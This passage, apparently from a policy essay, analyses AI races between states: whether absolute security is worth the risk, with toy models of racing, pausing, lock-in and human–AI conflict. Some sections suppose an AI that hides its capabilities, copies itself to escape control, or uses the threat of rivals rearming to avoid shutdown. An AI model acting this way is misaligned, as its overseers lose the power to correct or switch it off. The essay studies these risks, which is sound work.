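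The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) makes a related case against centralisation. It argues that the United States can beat China at developing the best AI but not at centralising power, which an authoritarian government does without giving up anything at home. A more open system would use a strength that China could not copy without loosening its own control. The article seems right about what democracies are trying to protect, but it is less clear that openness would help win the kind of race Aschenbrenner described, in which a rival can copy whatever the leader shares.

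### Loss of control as the return of a rival

A ruler who had replaced people with AI would also have fewer people to check the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the 2025 report, pointed out that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would make it much easier for the AI to take power itself.

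Even a winner with nothing to fear from other countries would face a version of this danger from its own AI, because an AI that can defeat the armed forces of every other great power can presumably defeat its owner's as well. AI agents exceeded their authority several times in 2026, including when models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *Locked Down*, Leicht treats that incident as minor compared with the harm that more capable systems could do in the wrong hands.

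The owner and such a system could end up in a security dilemma. The owner wants to be able to inspect, change or switch off the AI. If being changed or switched off would defeat the AI's aims, the AI has a reason to hide what it can do or to copy itself elsewhere. An owner that notices this has a reason to tighten its controls, which gives the AI more reason to escape them.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024) applied Fearon's theory of war between states to conflict between people and AI systems. It gave several reasons to think that the two sides would often fail to reach or keep a peaceful deal.

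People and an AI could easily misjudge each other's strength. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to see why it acts as it does, and the AI might interpret the same evidence differently. Each side could therefore expect to win.

The winner would also face a commitment problem with its own AI, because the AI, as the rising power, might break its promises once it became stronger. People's promises to the AI would be unreliable too, since it could not sue them if they altered it after agreeing not to.

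Finally, people and AI systems might lack the conventions that help states limit their wars. States can often recognise a border or river as a natural place to stop fighting, but there may be no such obvious line between people and AI systems that share computer networks.

Goldstein suggested measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast they improve, designing AI to be more like people and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), he and the legal scholar Peter Salib proposed giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AI systems would then both gain from trade, and either side would lose those gains by attacking the other.

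His analysis applies mainly to AI with roughly human abilities. An AI far stronger than its owner would have less need to bargain, because it could easily take what it wanted. Giving an AI rights would also reduce its owner's control. The more property and influence the AI had, the harder it would be for the owner to claim that no one else could seriously harm them.

Switching the AI off might not restore the owner's security either. If the winner's position depended on AI that found hidden missiles and intercepted attacks, the defeated states could rearm once it stopped working. The owner would have to choose between keeping a system it no longer trusted and facing its old rivals again. A system that understood this could use the threat of rearmament to keep itself running, leaving the owner with great power over other states but little control over the AI that provided it.

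An AI that took over might still have reasons to keep people alive. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* uses a simple economic model to explain how an AI seeking wealth might behave in three situations, each worse for people than the one before. If people could move from one superintelligence to another, competition would limit how badly each treated them. If a single AI controlled everyone, it would rule as an autocrat but keep people productive because it had an interest in what they produced. If the AI had no long-term interest in them, people could still refuse to supply future goods unless it paid for the present ones.

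The single-ruler case resembles the economist Mancur Olson's comparison of roving and stationary bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, while a stationary one takes less so that people will go on working. As an illustration, say that people would produce 100 a year if left alone, and that an AI that takes a share *t* of their output reduces it to 100(1 − *t*). The AI then receives

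100*t*(1 − *t*)

The AI collects the most each year when it takes half of what people produce. People then produce 50 instead of 100, and the AI takes 25 and leaves them 25. Seizing a whole year's output of 100 and leaving nothing for the future would make the AI worse off over time, as long as it valued each year at more than 75% of the year before. A patient AI would therefore keep people alive at a quarter of their former income.

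This reasoning works only if the AI needs what people produce. If robots could use the same land and energy to give it more than 25 a year, it would do better to replace the people. American farmers had reason to keep their horses and mules healthy, and the country had more than 25 million of them in 1915. Once tractors and cars could do the animals' work, the number fell to about 3 million by 1960. A superintelligence may also want something other than wealth, in which case people's output would give it no reason to protect them.

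Even if the optimistic version is right, the winner would not have absolute security. It would have become a population whose safety depended on remaining useful to a stronger power.

### How long a victory could last

Even if the winner kept control of its AI and avoided a coup, it would still have to prevent every fatal threat for as long as it wanted to last, and small yearly risks compound. Governments have so far been unable to do this for long. Their founders die, their successors want different things, people reinterpret the rules, and rebels or foreigners eventually force a change.

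Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could end this pattern by making it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. *What is lock-in*, an online explainer, gives a definition from Riedel that links this to Bostrom's singleton. An AGI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time.

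The argument depends on a difference between people and software. A new official may misunderstand the founders or disagree with them, while a copied AI system can have exactly the same goals as the original. An institution could store many copies of its goals and compare them regularly, so that it could detect and replace any copy that had changed. If a dispute arose about what a rule meant, the institution could consult an AI saved from its founding, as if a country could ask the people who wrote its constitution.

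Error correction can make failure very unlikely. In this hypothetical example, each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted on any day, independently of the others. Every day the institution compares all the copies and restores any that differ from the majority, so it fails only if more than half become corrupted on the same day.

| Number of copies | Chance of failure on a given day | Chance of at least one failure in a million years |
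|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 330,000 | Nearly certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 97% |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | 1.3% |
| 9 | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.005% |

Four extra copies reduce near-certain failure to a small risk, and two more make that risk tiny. But the table assumes the copies fail independently. If there were also a one-in-a-billion chance each day that a single cause corrupted all of them, the institution would have about a 31% chance of failing within a million years, however many copies it kept. An enemy who found one flaw in the software could corrupt every copy, as could an insider with permission to update them all.

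Perfect copying also preserves mistakes. If the original goals were badly specified, the majority vote would remove any copy that corrected them. The institution would also have to learn new facts and handle situations its founders never imagined. A rule against harming citizens, for instance, leaves open whether a new kind of mind is a citizen. Consulting saved founders would help only if they could understand the question, and two faithful copies that had learned different things might give different answers.

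An institution also needs enough power to defend its goals. Finnveden and his co-authors assume that it could use loyal AI systems to prevent rebellion and would be strong enough to survive natural disasters. They recognise that an encounter with an alien civilisation could still end the institution. Even a powerful civilisation would end if its energy ran out, though stars will shine for a very long time.

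Their argument shows that a stable order of this kind is more feasible than history suggests, provided that developers can make AI systems with reliably stable goals, which they cannot do yet. A government that tried to build such an order would have to hand enforcement to systems that resisted later changes, including changes the government itself wanted. Its leaders might then be unable to control the institution they had created.

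In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, William MacAskill, Davidson's colleague at Forethought, also says that AGI-enforced institutions could fix the future's course for a very long time, as could a global concentration of power or the widespread settlement of space. He is not very confident that such events will happen.

### Whether settlers would become new rivals

A winner that controlled the whole Earth could still lose its position by expanding into space. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argued that large-scale settlement of space would increase the danger of catastrophe. Settlers on different worlds would develop separate societies and might eventually become different species. They could also use technology for deflecting asteroids away from a planet to direct one towards it.

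A government on Earth could supervise settlements in the solar system fairly closely, since light takes only a few hours to reach Neptune. Settlements around other stars would be much harder to supervise, because even the nearest star is over four light-years away and a question and its answer would take more than eight years. If a settlement ten light-years away rebelled, Earth would learn of it ten years later. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another hundred years to arrive, giving the settlement 110 years to prepare, perhaps with technology as advanced as Earth's.

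The winner could reduce this risk by using the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* and sending AI systems with the same goals to every settlement. These systems would act as the winner wanted without instructions from Earth. But the winner could not repair a distant system quickly, and a settlement that changed its goals could produce many descendants before anyone noticed. The winner could forbid settlement instead, but it would then have to prevent every unauthorised departure for as long as it wanted to remain safe.

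The danger also depends on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in a war between stars, which nobody knows. If defenders had it, distant settlements could be independent without threatening Earth, and everyone would have something close to the passive security that Jervis described. If attackers had it, for example because a small, fast object could devastate a planet without warning, the winner would have to trust every settlement it allowed.

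## Are the gains worth the risks of trying?

Even if a winner still had to fear coups, disobedient AI and distant settlements, it might be safer than a state that spends centuries beside nuclear-armed rivals. But it would first have to survive the attempt, so a government considering one has to weigh a large danger within a few years against a smaller one that recurs every year.

### What could go wrong in a race

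Rendall and colleagues see three ways a race to superintelligence could end badly for the state that starts it. A rival could overtake it, the race could cause a war, or the winner could lose control of its AI.

At most one state can win the race, and it might not be the United States. War could start with the preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. China claims Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

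Competition makes loss of control more likely because careless AI development is faster than careful development. Competitors have less time for safety research, keep their methods secret and find it harder to work together. The least cautious project may also decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes probably could not afford to train today's largest models, so the number of serious competitors is smaller.

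A state can lower its risk of being overtaken by skimping on safety, but that raises its risk of losing control of its AI. Aschenbrenner thought a long lead would solve this, but Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed three things: that China would not attack first, that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and that American leaders would care about making AI safe. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares about this. Administrations change, but whichever one is in office when the United States gains the lead will decide how to use it.

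### The attempt against continued rivalry

Suppose, for illustration, that a bid for an overwhelming AI advantage has an 80% chance of avoiding a catastrophic war and, if it does, a 70% chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. The bid then has a 56% chance (0.8 × 0.7) of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose also that a winner who keeps control faces no further danger, while continued rivalry carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year.

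Rivalry then has a 90% chance of lasting a century without catastrophe, and this chance falls below 56% only after about 580 years. Over one century, the attempt would be safer only if rivalry's yearly risk were above about 0.58%.

The answer therefore depends on how far ahead someone looks. A government that cares mainly about its living citizens and their grandchildren should prefer rivalry. Someone who cares as much about people a thousand years from now might prefer trying for absolute security, because rivalry has only a 37% chance of lasting that long. Rendall and colleagues' own pessimism about nuclear deterrence supports this argument for a race.

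The long-term case is fragile, however. Each row of this table changes one assumption in the example.

| Change | Years before the attempt is the safer choice |
|---|---|
| None | 580 |
| Rivalry's yearly risk is 1% | 58 |
| Rivalry's yearly risk is 0.05% | 1,160 |
| Rivalry's yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century | Never |
| The winner still faces a yearly risk of 0.02% | 720 |
| The winner still faces a yearly risk of 0.1% | Never |
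| The bid has an even chance of producing no advantage and leaving a rivalry with a yearly risk of 0.3% | 1,240 |

States can reduce the risks of rivalry with arms control, better warning systems and reliable ways to talk in a crisis. Over several centuries they would have many chances to do so. A state that tried and failed to disarm its rivals could undo that work, since they would have little reason to trust it again.

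Rivalry could also become more dangerous. Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the background risk to humanity's survival seems likely to grow as other powerful technologies appear. If that risk is 1% a year, trying becomes the better choice within a lifetime.

The example also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. A nuclear war might kill most people in the countries that fought it but leave survivors who could rebuild, while an unstoppable superintelligence might kill everyone or leave people permanently powerless. If so, losing control should count for more than a war, which favours rivalry.

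### What waiting is worth

A state that wants to make the attempt does not have to make it now. Suppose ten more years of safety research would raise the chance of keeping control from 70% to 90%. With an 80% chance of avoiding war, the attempt's chance of success would rise from 56% to 72%, or to 71% after allowing for a risk of about 1% from ten more years of rivalry. Waiting would be a mistake only if it lowered the chance of avoiding war from 80% to below about 63%.

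In an earlier model by Binder, which Bostrom mentions, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage gain in safety no longer exceeds the yearly background risk. In the example, the chance of control grows by about 2.5% a year, 25 times the yearly risk from rivalry.

Nobody knows whether extra time would make AI development that much safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, examines this problem by modelling a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. Its scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, and covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the chance of irreversibly losing control during those months is 75%, compared with 30% in the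 example. At 75%, the attempt would avoid catastrophe only 20% of the time, and rivalry would be safer for about 1,600 years.

Gan then considers a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research before following the same development path. Because computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to keep to the original pace. It can use much of the rest for more safety research. This lowers the risk from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in Gan's central estimate.

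The result depends on how productive safety research is, which no one has measured. If it were less than 57% as productive as Gan estimates, no plan could hold the risk to about 1% a month without delaying development by more than a year. A pause would also not remove the danger from AI systems already in use.

Gan allows only a year's delay because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about that long to catch up if the leader stopped. A leader could wait ten years without losing its lead only if the rival waited too. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

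Waiting also has a price that the example leaves out, since superintelligence might cure diseases and slow ageing. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that success would give them about 1,400. An immediate launch then lengthens their lives on average if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

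(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Even when Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. He suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

His figure of 170,000 deaths a day means that about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. In the example, waiting is still better for people alive today. If a failed bid killed everyone, an immediate bid would leave an average of 4.5 billion of today's 8 billion people alive. After ten years, 7.4 billion would remain, and a bid with a 71% chance of success would leave an average of 5.3 billion alive.

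Bostrom's argument supports building superintelligence, but not using it to dominate other states, since a joint project could produce the same medical advances. He also counts only the interests of existing people, and notes that very long delays can be justified if all possible future generations count too.

### When rivals would both wait

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety level wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

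If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is

1 − *μ*/(*en*)

or zero if that is negative. Here *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 1, two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 have a 50% chance of disaster, and five such teams have an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely.

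In this model, teams that know more face a higher risk of disaster. If the two bitter rivals know each other's skill, their chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead cuts safety to protect that lead.

Edward Roussel, Lode Lauwaert and colleagues update this approach in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Leonard Dung co-wrote both this preprint and the article with Rendall, so the two analyses are not independent.

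In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If there is a catastrophe, both states get −*C*. A state that pauses takes every precaution, while one that races is faster but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on expert surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. They acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain.

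Take two equally capable states in a contest where the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and both have a fairly clear idea of what superintelligence requires. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that races against a paused rival wins about 82% of the time, so racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.6. But if the rival is already racing, pausing is better only if *C* is above about 8.9.

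Roussel and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into four "worlds" by the cost of catastrophe and the gap in capability between the states. Their formulas give these ranges of *C* for equal states and for a leader that would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

| World | What the states do | Equal states | Strong leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
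| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A moratorium can therefore serve both states' interests, but at moderate values of *C* equal states would keep to it only if they trusted each other. Narrowing the gap between winning and losing would help. If the loser kept 30% of the value of victory, the limits for equal states would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. This gives some support to Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's plans for sharing the benefits of AI, provided that rivals believed the offer before the race ended.

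In a winner-takes-all contest, a catastrophe loss of *C* has the same effect as an enmity of 1/(1 + *C*) in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so fearing catastrophe more works like hating the rival less. Roussel and colleagues present a very large *C* as a departure from that model, but it is equivalent to an enmity close to zero.

The preprint's model leaves out war and lets each state choose only once. It also assumes that if both states pause, one still builds superintelligence safely, so it compares a careless race with a careful one and is little help in judging whether to stop for good. Governments would act on their own estimates of *C*. Roussel and colleagues argue that these are rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. But a poll does not show what a government would give up, and in November 2026 President Trump was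 still rejecting international regulation.

States could also watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models AI companies that do this, where each can stop developing at any time but cannot start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, they stop at a definite point. Both may keep racing until disaster strikes if they learn too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop.

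This need not contradict the finding that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues consider what happens when teams learn how skilled their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh consider whether each company can see that the other has stopped. Inspectors who confirmed a halt without revealing technical progress might provide the useful kind of information and withhold the harmful kind.

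*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a later paper by the same economists, models companies that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances. If the risk of disaster is low, the companies race. At intermediate risk they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk only restraint lasts. Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide their best systems, because each could build a larger lead before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest both models may also apply to the United States and China.

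### Who takes the risk and who gains

In these models, the companies or states that choose whether to race are also the ones that could win. Most people who would suffer from a failed bid can do neither. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if an American bid ended in human extinction, about 96% of those killed would have had no vote in choosing the government that made it.

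In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that cannot win and has no preference between the competitors would want both to pause even if a catastrophe were only slightly worse than a safe defeat. The competitors keep racing even when a catastrophe would be much worse than that, because each might win. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model take even less account of outsiders, since they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies also counted the losses to society.

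Bostrom's surgery analogy has the same weakness. A patient may accept a dangerous operation for himself, but a government that seeks dominance makes the choice for everyone, including people who would rather wait and children who have more to lose. A bystander might still benefit if the winner shared its medicine and prevented wars.

Bostrom's calculation also gives older people more reason to hurry. Someone with 15 years left to live could accept a 99% risk, compared with 97% for someone with 40 years left. Political leaders are usually older than the people they govern. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

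*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an online essay, similarly finds that people who care mostly about their own survival should accept a larger risk than the few percent that could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole.

### The fear that someone worse will win

A government might accept all of this and still race because it expects a worse rival to win otherwise. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return, with officials accepting a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

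The earlier example can show when this reply works. Let a government value its own safe victory and a century of rivalry without catastrophe at 1 each, and a catastrophe at 0. Life under a victorious rival is worth *v*. If the government holds back, its rival makes a bid of its own with probability *r*, and that bid also has a 56% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Holding back is then worth

0.9(1 − *r*) + 0.56*rv*

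and bidding is worth 0.56. A government that thinks defeat is as bad as death (*v* = 0) should hold back only if *r* is below about 38%. If it thinks life under the rival would be half as good as victory, the limit is about 55%. If it does not mind who wins, it should always hold back.

This assumes that no rival can overtake a government that bids. If the government has only an even chance of beating its rival, half of all safe outcomes are defeats, so the limit for a government that thinks defeat is as bad as death rises from 38% to about 69%. Fear of a worse winner is therefore a better reason for a clear leader to race than for a state in a close contest.

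The value of *r* also depends on what the government does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues think China is not clearly trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and worry that talk of a race could persuade it to try. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race came almost entirely from people associated with the United States. However, Roussel and colleagues report that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Foreign officials may find it hard to distinguish a company's plan like this from a government's bid for dominance.

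People may also take more risks because they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but each participant who chose it accumulated a personal risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early choices all encouraged unsafe development, so an appetite for risk was not the only cause. The participants were not governments and did not endanger anyone else, so the experiment shows only that people can be tempted to develop unsafely even when they bear the risk themselves.

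A government that fears a reckless rival could try to make the rival's AI safer instead of racing it. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of their AI, and that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But safer AI makes racing more attractive, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns. If shared research raised everyone's chance of keeping control from 0.7 to 0.9, a bid would avoid catastrophe 72% of the time. The government that values life under its rival at half the value of victory would then hold back only if *r* were below about 33%, instead of 55%. If a race was coming anyway, sharing would cut the chance of catastrophe from 44% to 28%. If sharing led states to race when they would otherwise have accepted a century of rivalry, the chance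 would rise from 10% to 28%.
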